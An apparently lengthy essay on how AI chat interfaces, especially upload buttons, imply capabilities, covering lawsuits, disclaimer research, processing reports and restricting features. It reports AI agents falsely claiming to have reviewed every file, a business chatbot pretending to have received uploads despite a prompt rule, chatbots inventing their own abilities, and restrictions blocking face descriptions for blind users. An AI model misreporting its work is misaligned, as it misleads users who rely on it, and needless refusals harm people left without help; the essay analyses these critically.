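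After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that both names were misleading and violated state law. The California DMV adopted this conclusion that December, as it announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

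Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It has nevertheless asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the decision, Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. Tesla argues in its complaint that the DMV failed to prove that consumers thought the cars could operate without human supervision. The case about Alaskan crafts failed for lack of the same kind of evidence.

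The DMV ruled against the names despite the disclosures and the promise of future updates. That should worry companies that add a control before the feature behind it is ready, such as a button for uploading recordings to a model that can't transcribe them yet. But "Full Self-Driving" describes in words what the car is supposed to do, while a regulator who objects to a paperclip icon first has to establish what the icon means.

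A federal judge had allowed thousands of California car buyers to sue Tesla together over a statement on its website that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. On October 16, 2026, an appeals court threw out that order because the buyers couldn't show that all of them had been exposed to the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues.

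ChatGPT users might find exposure easier to prove, since anyone who attaches a file through the button has seen it, and OpenAI may have records of who did. They would still have to show that they all understood the button in much the same way. Someone who subscribed before using it would struggle to argue that it led them to pay.

Tesla has dropped the "Full Self-Driving" name in Europe to help win approval for the software, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). It now calls the software "Tesla Assisted Driving", The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism* reports. Regulators who must approve a product before launch can evidently influence its name without first winning a deception case.

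### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as trustworthy, reliable and safe when it was none of these.

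Florida's evidence about the marketing is mostly words and pictures. One advertising campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, including by diagnosing crop problems. Florida also cites social media posts that allegedly encouraged people to trust ChatGPT with their healthcare, and chief executive Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It alleges that OpenAI's promotion led users to believe ChatGPT could diagnose medical conditions, and that the advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

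The complaint also mentions uploads, but that passage only describes the product. It states without qualification that OpenAI's later models can "analyze uploaded files". Florida's lawyers seem to have assumed, as many users do, that the upload feature means the model can analyze the files.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), each state filed in its own courts and accuses the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The states also allege that ChatGPT can give dangerous medical advice.

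Part of the states' case is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This is closer to an argument about an interface than Florida's objections to advertisements are, but it concerns how ChatGPT talks, not which files it accepts. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Kentucky had already objected to the human-like design of another chatbot, Character.AI, in a suit described in Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

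Uploads play a larger part in a suit by Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that he gave ChatGPT his medical records, including X-rays and lab results, for advice on his digestive problems. GPT-4o allegedly diagnosed a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement. In July 2025, he had a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, and his doctors reportedly thought his immobility had probably caused it.

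The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public that GPT-4o had safeguards to recognize possible medical crises and encourage people to get professional help. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports a further allegation, that the chatbot at first told Winters to see a doctor but dropped this advice in later conversations. In their summary of the case, his lawyers present the uploads as a sign of how much he relied on ChatGPT, but they don't argue there that the upload button promised a competent reading of an X-ray.

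The states and Winters still have to prove all of these allegations. Even if they win, the courts may not have to decide whether a button can be a claim. The Tesla decision and the Workado settlement were both about words.

A closer case is a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Australia, which found that Google had misled some Android users with its settings screens. The screens gave the impression that a setting called Location History controlled whether Google kept users' location data, but a second setting, on by default, also allowed Google to keep it. The court considered what the screens left out as well as the text they displayed. But those settings had names and explanatory text, so the ruling doesn't settle whether an unlabelled paperclip icon can mislead people by itself.

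## Telling users what the model can do with their input

The Australian court found Google's settings screens misleading partly because of what they left out. An upload button leaves out far more. A company could supply the missing information in a permanent notice under the message box, a help page, a warning when someone attaches a file, or a report afterwards on which pages reached the model. These are all forms of *capability disclosure*. The permanent notice is the easiest to provide but probably the least useful.

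### Microsoft's first two guidelines

Microsoft researchers published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction in 2019. Under the first two, designers should make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* describes the second as helping users understand how often the system may make mistakes.

For the first guideline, Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* has since suggested a short introduction to what the system does. For the second, Microsoft suggests matching the precision of the wording to the system's performance. By that standard, "Search this report" would be a better label than "Read this report" if the model receives only some of the pages.

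A company could follow both guidelines by truthfully telling the woman with the pension report that its app can answer questions about PDFs and gets nine out of ten right. She still wouldn't know that the model had received only the first 165 of her 300 pages.

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested what happens when a product discloses its error rate. Their email assistant highlighted requests for meetings, and they set its accuracy at 50% because people in a pretest had expected about 75%. In the first study, 116 people tried a demo, and some then saw a gauge showing the 50% figure. On an 11-point scale from 0% to 100%, expected accuracy averaged 6.77 among people who saw the gauge and 7.92 among those who didn't. The gauge lowered expectations by about 12 percentage points, but people who saw it still expected, on average, more than 50% accuracy.

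In the second study, 325 people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were wrong about ten emails, but one mostly missed real requests and the other mostly highlighted sentences that weren't requests. Some participants first saw the gauge, looked at worked examples or adjusted a slider that controlled how readily the assistant highlighted sentences. As a group, these participants were more accepting of the version that missed requests. Their acceptance averaged 5.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.56 for people who had no preparation. Only the slider had a significant effect by itself, though the gauge came close. Preparation made no significant difference to acceptance of the other version.

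Preparation made people more forgiving of a poor assistant, which is good for a company that wants to keep customers. But it did not significantly improve people's accuracy on the emails, so it was not much help to the customers. Accuracy probably didn't improve much because people who know the error rate is 50% can expect the assistant to be wrong about roughly ten of the 20 emails without knowing which ones.

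### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

A permanent notice usually gives even less information than the gauge. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's standard warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

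The title overstates this result. The estimate is imprecise enough that the warning could have halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people typically give an adviser in such experiments. A warning can't have much effect on people who already distrust the advice, so the trial doesn't show how it would affect a patient who believes whatever ChatGPT tells them.

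In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) got a better result from a disclaimer. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might lack information about their situation. Others saw the model's least certain words highlighted, or got an argument that didn't state the answer.

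On the logic questions, only the reminder significantly improved people's judgement about when to follow the advice. Highlighting uncertain words and withholding the answer made people reject more bad advice, but they tended to reject more good advice too. None of the three improved this judgement for the jars, and none significantly improved final scores on either task. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed reminder would keep working after people had seen it many times.

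People can also notice a warning, believe it and still not act on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and considered it less objective than people who didn't see the banner. But they were about as convinced that they were in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship. The results don't rule out a small effect on how right people felt, and people may find it harder to discount flattery than to allow for a missing page. Still, this banner was much more specific than "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

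A notice might even make people trust an answer more. One of the 52 survey participants in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. The survey can't show how common that reaction is. Its measure of a disclaimer's influence is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 from people who saw one in a banner.

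*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compared 18 studies of how people use AI answers that may be wrong. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. A user who reads "the model did not receive the charts" can see that claims about the charts need checking, which "Check important info" does not make clear.

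### Disclaimers written by the model

A model can also include a disclaimer in its answer, but a later version may leave it out. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers, compared with 0.97% for the 2025 models.

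The study counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional, so an answer ending "I suggest you consult your physician" counted as having no disclaimer. For many patients, that suggestion is more useful than a disclaimer. The study also used the companies' APIs, so it would have missed any notice an app displays around the answer.

Their figures for images are less reliable. They report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but one of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average of the four models' rates is about 10%. But disclaimers nearly disappeared from some companies' models. GPT-4o included them for 11.7% of mammograms in its May 2024 version and for none by November.

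It isn't clear why this happened. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, suggests that companies may be trying to win users' trust as they compete for customers. More accurate models also tended to include fewer disclaimers, so the change may partly be a side effect of other improvements. If general warnings do as little as the experiments suggest, patients may not have lost much. But a company that wants users to see a particular fact every time should have the app display it rather than rely on the model to mention it.

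### Why the model is a poor source

O'Brien and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the WildChat logs. One user, told that the chatbot couldn't decode some text, insisted that it could. The chatbot then claimed that it could "run a simulation of the code in my environment", though it had no environment to run anything in. Someone who has seen a chatbot make false claims about itself may reasonably keep pressing even when it correctly says it can't do something, because they can't tell which statement is true.

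O'Brien and colleagues suggest adding a set of icons or a standardized "specs sheet" to the interface. Either would have to describe the product rather than the model, because a company can offer the same model with web search in one app and without it in another. They also argue that showing which common features are missing may matter more than showing which are present, because people tend to overestimate automated assistants. ChatGPT could, for instance, display "Can't transcribe recordings" next to GPT-6.2 in the model menu.

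OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to be honest about what they can do with a user's input. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said that models should be forthright by default about their knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions. They also said that a model that can complete only part of a task should make clear where its answer falls short. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and be honest about what it did and didn't do.

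These are good rules, but a model can't follow them without the relevant information. If the software removes the charts from a report and doesn't tell the model, the model can honestly say the report has no charts. It could also summarize the first 165 pages without knowing that there were 135 more. Companies therefore need to train the model to be honest and give it an accurate account of what the software passed on. Asadi and colleagues' false attachment count shows what can happen when that account is wrong.

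Even a model with the right information may not report it truthfully. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the agents had records of which files they had opened, but many still claimed to have reviewed every file.

### Help pages and warnings at upload

A help page can include details that don't fit in a notice under the message box. For example, OpenAI's guide for Enterprise customers explained how ChatGPT divided its context window among several documents. This helps administrators choosing a product and anyone trying to work out why an answer went wrong, but most users have no reason to look at a help page.

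Like other fine print, a help page also offers a company limited legal protection. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

A warning at the moment of upload gives people a chance to work around the problem by splitting a PDF, attaching a screenshot of an important chart or switching to a model that accepts recordings. *Chat UI and the invisible sandbox* (Benson, 2025), a software developer's essay on chat interfaces, similarly argues for rejecting requests early so that the user can try another approach.

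Google's warning about large files comes at roughly the right time but is too general. For a 101-page PDF in the Claude app, a better warning would be: "Claude will receive the text of this PDF but not its charts. To include the charts, split the PDF into files of 100 pages or fewer." The app already has the page count, so it could display this warning before the user types a question.

An upload warning can't cover everything, because some of what the model receives depends on the question. When the software searches a long report, it selects passages only after the user asks something. At upload, it can warn that the model will get the later pages only through search, but not that the model will miss a particular page, such as page 240.

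### A report on what the model received

The user can get that information only from a report produced after the answer. The table below uses an imaginary assistant that puts the first 165 pages of a report in the context window, searches the rest and doesn't pass on images.

**Illustration: processing report for "Pension fund annual report.pdf" (300 pages)**

| Part of the file | What the model received for this answer |
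|---|---|
| Pages 1–165 | All readable text |
| Pages 166–290 and 295–300 | Six passages, from pages 188, 203, 204 and 251 |
| Pages 291–294 | Nothing, because these pages are scans with no readable text |
| Charts and pictures | None of the 36 |
| What you can do | Ask for a separate summary of pages 166–300, or attach a screenshot of a chart |

The woman with the pension report would know that the model had seen very little of the second half, where the notes to the accounts are, and she could ask for a summary of that half or read it herself. She still wouldn't know that page 240 contains the warning about the employer. For a recording, the equivalent line might be "Transcribed 0:00 to 31:40 of 52:10", which would show that the transcript stopped early. An agent reviewing 100 files could list the ones it never opened.

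The software should produce this report from its own record of what it sent to the model, because a model writing the report could invent page numbers as easily as it invents the output of a program. Smyth and colleagues checked agents' claims in a similar way.

For an uploaded document, "received" is accurate, but "read" suggests that the model understood the pages or used them in its answer, and the software can't establish either. Ben-Levi and colleagues' work on images suggests that a model may answer from the text of the question even when it has the picture.

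No experiment described here tests such a report, and the closest evidence is indirect. Blanchard and colleagues list cues that have changed what users do, including explicit statements that no source data exist, though they doubt that a company's assistant would volunteer such a statement. They also find that source citations tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, apparently because they make the answers easier to check, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. A processing report should therefore link to the pages it lists and leave out any paragraph about how carefully the assistant worked.

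In the experiments on citations, people trusted answers with links even when the links were invalid. A line such as "All 30 pages received" could likewise make someone more confident in a summary that gets the deficit wrong. Before launching such a report, a company should test whether it helps people find planted errors or just makes them feel better informed.

### Objections to disclosure

Many people ignore notices, which makes help pages nearly useless and is a serious problem for permanent notices too, although in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment people evidently took in the banner and still followed the chatbot's lead. An upload warning or processing report is harder to ignore because it concerns the user's own file and suggests something to do. But users would soon stop noticing it if it appeared at full length for every two-page letter. A company could instead show one short line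 when the model receives the whole file and a prominent message when it doesn't. Showing nothing for complete files would be riskier, because users would then take the absence of a warning to mean that the model had everything, even if the warning system had failed.

AI companies also change their limits often, sometimes within weeks, so a help page or specs sheet that someone has to update by hand soon goes out of date. An upload warning can stay accurate if it uses the same settings as the software that processes the file. A processing report describes a single answer, so later changes can't make it wrong.

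The third objection is that average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the model will handle a particular file. An assistant that is right about 95% of PDFs may be wrong about nearly all scanned ones, and the user needs to know which kind they have. This objection rules out the accuracy gauge and any specs sheet that gives a single score. A processing report avoids part of the problem, because it lists which of the file's pages reached the model. But it can't show whether the model understood them, and companies can offer little except averages on that question.

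An app can at least give averages for files and tasks similar to the user's. "In our tests, this model misread about one chart in eight" would be more useful beside a chart than an overall accuracy score, if the company had tested charts like the ones people upload. The user still wouldn't know whether the model had misread their chart. If the app showed the chart next to the model's reading of it, many users could check for themselves. That wouldn't work for an X-ray, because most patients can't read one.

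## Removing or restricting controls the model cannot support

When users can't check an answer themselves, such as an interpretation of an X-ray, a company may do better not to offer one. *Capability gating* means making a control or task unavailable, or routing it elsewhere, unless the system meets a set standard for it. A company can apply this restriction when someone tries to attach a file, after the upload but before the model answers, or when someone asks for a task the model does badly.

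### Disabling the button

A user of OpenAI's forum, probably writing in late 2024, complained in *File upload UX bug in macOS app* that nothing in ChatGPT's Mac app showed that the "mini" models couldn't take attachments. The user wanted OpenAI to disable the plus button for those models and use a tooltip or alert to tell people to choose another model. One of those models was probably o1-mini, which OpenAI added to the app on October 30, 2024, according to the *ChatGPT MacOS app release notes*.

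The easiest restriction to build is one based on the selected model, because the app already has a record of which model that is. ChatGPT could refuse recordings when the user has selected GPT-6.2, which can't transcribe them, or offer to switch to GPT-6. The app has to check again if the user changes models after attaching something. In January 2025, OpenAI fixed a bug in the Mac app that detached images when users switched models, so before then someone could have attached a chart, switched models and sent their question without it.

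Users also need to know why a button is disabled. In June 2025, paying subscribers complained in *Unable to upload files on my chat gpt plus plan* about the message "Add file is unavailable". One had just subscribed in order to upload files. OpenAI's support staff told another that o1 and o1-mini didn't support uploads but GPT-4o did. Switching models worked immediately for that user and several others.

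In the thread *Safari Attachments and Browse disabled*, a user who hovered over the upload button saw a tooltip with only the words "disabled for". Changing models fixed the problem for some people, but one got the button back by changing internet connections. OpenAI was right to disable uploads for a model that couldn't take them, but people couldn't tell this from a fault, and some blamed their browser or their subscription.

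An app can also restrict uploads by length. In *Attachment Settings*, a guide to its workplace assistant, the software company Kore.ai describes a switch that limits uploads to files that fit in the model's context window. The other setting lets the assistant accept longer files and search them. The stricter setting would block the 300-page pension report for a model with a 128,000-token window. Because the app has to accept or reject the file before it receives the question, this prevents a summary based on half the report but also blocks a question about early retirement that a search would probably have answered.

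### Checking that the file arrived

Google's Gemini API marks a newly uploaded video as "PROCESSING", and the model can't use the video until the label changes to "ACTIVE". In *Video description generation using Api*, Sunny described a program that sent several short clips in turn. It got a description of the first clip but errors for the rest, because it hadn't waited for them to become active. Another developer posted an error message in *I'm getting an error when asking Gemini with text+files* that ended "not in an ACTIVE state and usage is not allowed".

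These developers were annoyed, but they did not get invented descriptions like those in the missing-image tests. Google also gives developers sample code that checks the label every five seconds before asking the model for a summary, and stops with an error if processing fails. The label shows only that the file is ready to use, not which parts of it the model will receive.

OpenAI similarly restricts very large images. Its API divides an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and, as of October 2026, rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches after any resizing. A 48-megapixel phone photo needs about 47,600. At the default setting, the API shrinks that photo for GPT-5.5 but rejects it for GPT-6 Astra. Rejection is less convenient, but the developer learns of the problem and can crop the photo, whereas people may not notice if the API shrinks a photographed page until its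 footnotes are illegible.

The musician in *Improving Trust* wanted ChatGPT to ask for the file whenever a message such as "Listen to this" arrives without one. Someone in the thread promised to pass the idea on but gave no date for a fix. Detecting a missing file from the message can be hard to automate, because "How's about this then?" could refer to lyrics typed a moment earlier. An upload that started and failed is much easier to catch. The app can hold back the answer and let the user retry or continue without the file, since some questions don't need it.

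### GPT-4V's limits

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 could take images, but most users had to wait until September for the feature. OpenAI first tested it with Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that this trial grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000, and that over a thousand other testers used the model for three months. Some blind testers reported that the model made errors confidently, such as listing a menu item that did not exist, though errors became rarer and less severe during the trial. OpenAI delayed the release for testing, but it didn't publish an accuracy level that the model had to reach first.

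Testers with medical training found that GPT-4V could read the same scan correctly once and incorrectly the next time. It could also confuse the patient's left and right, which is dangerous if a surgeon needs to know which lung has the tumor. OpenAI concluded that this version was not "fit for performing any medical function". Yet the GPT-4V system card lists requests about people that the model refused, and medical questions aren't among them.

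That list covered identifying people, inferring sensitive traits such as race, and drawing conclusions a photo couldn't support, such as what job someone has. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone. According to the Deccan Herald, OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal said in July 2023 that the model could identify some people, mainly public figures. OpenAI thus blocked a task the model could partly do, while allowing another it considered the model unfit for. Its concerns about faces included privacy, laws requiring consent, and misidentification.

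The restriction was hard on blind users. Jonathan Mosen had used the model to tell shampoo from conditioner in a hotel bathroom, but the app later stopped giving him any information about faces. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) pointed out that its users were asking for descriptions of people, not names. Without these descriptions, blind people had trouble checking their own appearance or enjoying family photos. Restricting only the naming of people would have addressed much of the privacy problem and kept the descriptions. OpenAI was already working on a way to describe faces without identifying anyone.

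Blind people can now get such descriptions, with mixed results. *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind* summarizes the experience of Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist who used Be My Eyes as a mirror. The app told her that her face might be closer to her culture's idea of beauty if her jaw were "less elongated", a judgement she can't check by looking. Be My Eyes does let users switch from the AI to a sighted volunteer, which is useful for tasks the model does badly.

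The medical limit remains as a warning. As of late August 2026, OpenAI told users in its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* that every ChatGPT model accepts images, but that the model is "not suitable" for specialized medical images like CT scans and shouldn't give medical advice. OpenAI's developer guide, which covers GPT-6 Astra, repeats the warning. The warning is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's Health tab, and it doesn't stop anyone from attaching a scan.

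The FAQ doesn't mention identifying people. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using its services to build facial recognition databases without consent or to identify people remotely in public in real time. OpenAI can close the accounts of customers who break these rules, but the rules don't disable any controls in the product.

OpenAI's policy on medical advice has a similar weakness. In October 2025, OpenAI banned using ChatGPT for tailored advice that requires a license unless a professional was involved. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients that the tools would keep working as before, so people could still ask medical questions. Muldowney and Bender, in *ChatGPT gave you bad medical advice?*, answered their own headline with "That's on you". The policy's current version is aimed at people who build or offer such tools for others, which is fairer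 to patients but doesn't change the upload button.

### Buttons a business can't remove

Many businesses put another company's chatbot on their websites, and its upload button comes with it. In *Ability to hide the attachment button*, user37258 complained that a chatbot from Elfsight, which sells website widgets, had gained an attachment button with no setting to remove it. Elfsight's staff supplied a few lines of code that hide it. In *Option to 'Disable' + for Image & File Upload*, Brain PR asked another platform for a way to turn off uploads for particular chatbots, and the request was still "In Review" nine months later. Kore.ai does give administrators such a switch.

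Disabling file uploads in a model's settings does not always remove the upload button. *Exploring blocking file upload while interacting with AI bot* describes a forum that Terenui ran on Discourse software. Terenui had turned off the model's vision setting and left its list of allowed attachments blank, but the upload icon still appeared beside the chat box.

Discourse's *Using PDF and attachment support with AI bots* helps show how this can mislead people. The forum has one setting for which files members may upload, the model has another for which documents it accepts, and the chatbot has a third for whether it passes uploads to the model. If the first allows PDFs and the third is off, a member can upload a contract that never reaches the model. Discourse could avoid this by showing the upload icon only when all three settings allow it.

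Another Elfsight customer had a worse problem. Dietrich reported in *Bug* (2026) that when a visitor asked something like "Did you get my uploaded files?", the company's chatbot would act as if it had received files even though nobody had sent any. In some cases it named internal files that the business had stored as reference material.

Elfsight changed the underlying model, but that didn't solve the problem. It then suggested adding a paragraph headed "HARD GATE" to the chatbot's instructions, telling the chatbot never to acknowledge a file unless one was attached. Elfsight also said 80% of responses were correct without any changes. Dietrich added similar instructions, but the chatbot still answered from the internal files.

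A restriction written only as an instruction works only if the model follows it. Dietrich argued that Elfsight's code should detect whether a visitor has uploaded a file. That seems right, because software can do this reliably and customers can't fix the problem by rewording a prompt. Elfsight's developers were still investigating after Dietrich sent a proposed solution in June.

A developer's restrictions also apply to businesses that use its model. Be My Eyes could ask OpenAI to allow descriptions of faces, but it couldn't restore them itself.

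### Soundslice builds the feature

A company can also make a false claim true by adding the missing feature. Soundslice turns photos of sheet music into scores that people can edit and play back. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations among the site's failed uploads. The screenshots showed ASCII tablature, a rough guitar notation typed in ordinary characters. After weeks of confusion, Holovaty tried ChatGPT and discovered that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import this notation to hear it.

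Soundslice couldn't do that and had never advertised that it could, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*. PC Gamer reported that Holovaty told the outlet about five to ten of these images arrived each day for a month or two. A few hundred arrived in total, many from new users who already had a false idea of the product.

The company considered putting disclaimers all over the site, but instead it built an importer for the notation and changed the text in its scanner to mention the new feature. The importer had been near the bottom of the list of software Holovaty expected to write that year. He was happy to help users but wondered whether companies should be "developing features in response to misinformation".

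This worked because the feature was small and users could hear whether the result was right. The failed uploads also appeared in Soundslice's error logs. If its scanner had turned the tablature into a plausible wrong tune, the company might have taken much longer to notice. A chatbot company can't make its model good at reading mammograms by writing a quick importer, but it can look for files that people keep attaching without success.

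### Working out when to restrict a task

For tasks that a model does imperfectly, a company has to compare the good answers with the errors users don't notice. A simple rule is to restrict the task if:

**missed errors × harm of each > good answers × benefit of each**

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a chart in a report, and the assistant gets 900 right. Each correct answer saves $2 worth of time, and each error the user misses costs $40. Another 1,000 people send photos of skin moles, and the assistant gets 950 right. Each correct answer is worth $20, and each error the user misses costs $10,000.

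| Invented example | Errors users miss | Harm (dollars) | Benefit (dollars) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, with no notice | 80 of 100 | 3,200 | 1,800 | Restrict |
| Charts, with a notice when one is missing | 30 of 100 | 1,200 | 1,800 | Allow |
| Moles | 45 of 50 | 450,000 | 19,000 | Restrict |

The model is equally accurate in the first two rows. The decision reverses because more people learn from a processing report that the chart never arrived. Without that report, the model would need to get just over 94% of the charts right for the same result.

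The assistant is more accurate with moles than with charts, but the rule still restricts its use on moles. Patients would have to catch at least 49 of the 50 errors for the benefits to outweigh the harm, and most can't tell a dangerous mole from a harmless one.

The rule also has to account for what people do after a refusal. On these figures, answering chart questions without a notice does 1,400 dollars more harm than good. Suppose some of the people refused switch to a worse assistant, which gets 800 charts in 1,000 right, and miss its errors at the same rate. If all 1,000 switched, the net harm would be 4,800 dollars. If those who don't switch read the chart themselves, restricting the task does more harm than answering without a notice once more than about 29% switch.

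Companies would struggle to fill in this table, especially the number of missed errors, though they could estimate that number by planting errors in a test. Harm to individuals is also easy to miss in an average, since saving a thousand people a few minutes each doesn't make up for the harm to one person who ignores a melanoma.

### Which restrictions are worth keeping

OpenAI's head of model behavior argued against broad refusals in a March 2025 post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. The post was about generating images, but the argument applies equally to uploads. Employees of an AI company can't foresee everything people will do with a new feature, and they tend to fear the worst case while ignoring the benefits a restriction prevents. A patient who gets bad advice may complain or sue, but someone the model could have helped will probably never know.

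Restrictions often have the greatest effect on people with the fewest alternatives. Mosen couldn't see the faces himself and might reasonably have preferred an imperfect description to none, as might a patient without a doctor. Refusing also protects a company legally but leaves the user without help, so companies may refuse too much.

A restriction can stay in place after the model has outgrown it. OpenAI called GPT-4V unfit for medicine in 2023, and the best models have since approached radiologists' accuracy on one difficult test, though OpenAI still warns people not to use ChatGPT for CT scans. If it had blocked medical images in 2023 and never lifted the block, users would be missing out on considerable progress.

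This argument is strong against refusing whole subjects, but it has almost no force against disabling an upload button for a model that can't take files, because the user loses no answer that could have come from the file. The same is true of stopping an answer after a failed upload, provided the user can choose to continue without the file. People who want to decide for themselves whether to trust an answer need to know that the model never got their document.

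Restrictions based on competence should be much narrower. A block on medical images would stop someone from photographing a lab report and asking what a word means, a question models answer well. A better restriction would stop the model from telling someone that a mole is harmless, because the patient can't check the answer and a mistake could be fatal. A company could keep this restriction until a model passed a published test on photos taken by ordinary people. Until then, the assistant could still explain the warning signs and help the user get an appointment. The company should repeat the test with every new model.

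Limits on identifying strangers need a different justification. Warning the user doesn't protect the person in the photo, who bears the risk and has not agreed to it. Better accuracy could increase that risk, since a model that recognized every face would be more useful to a stalker than one that often got names wrong.
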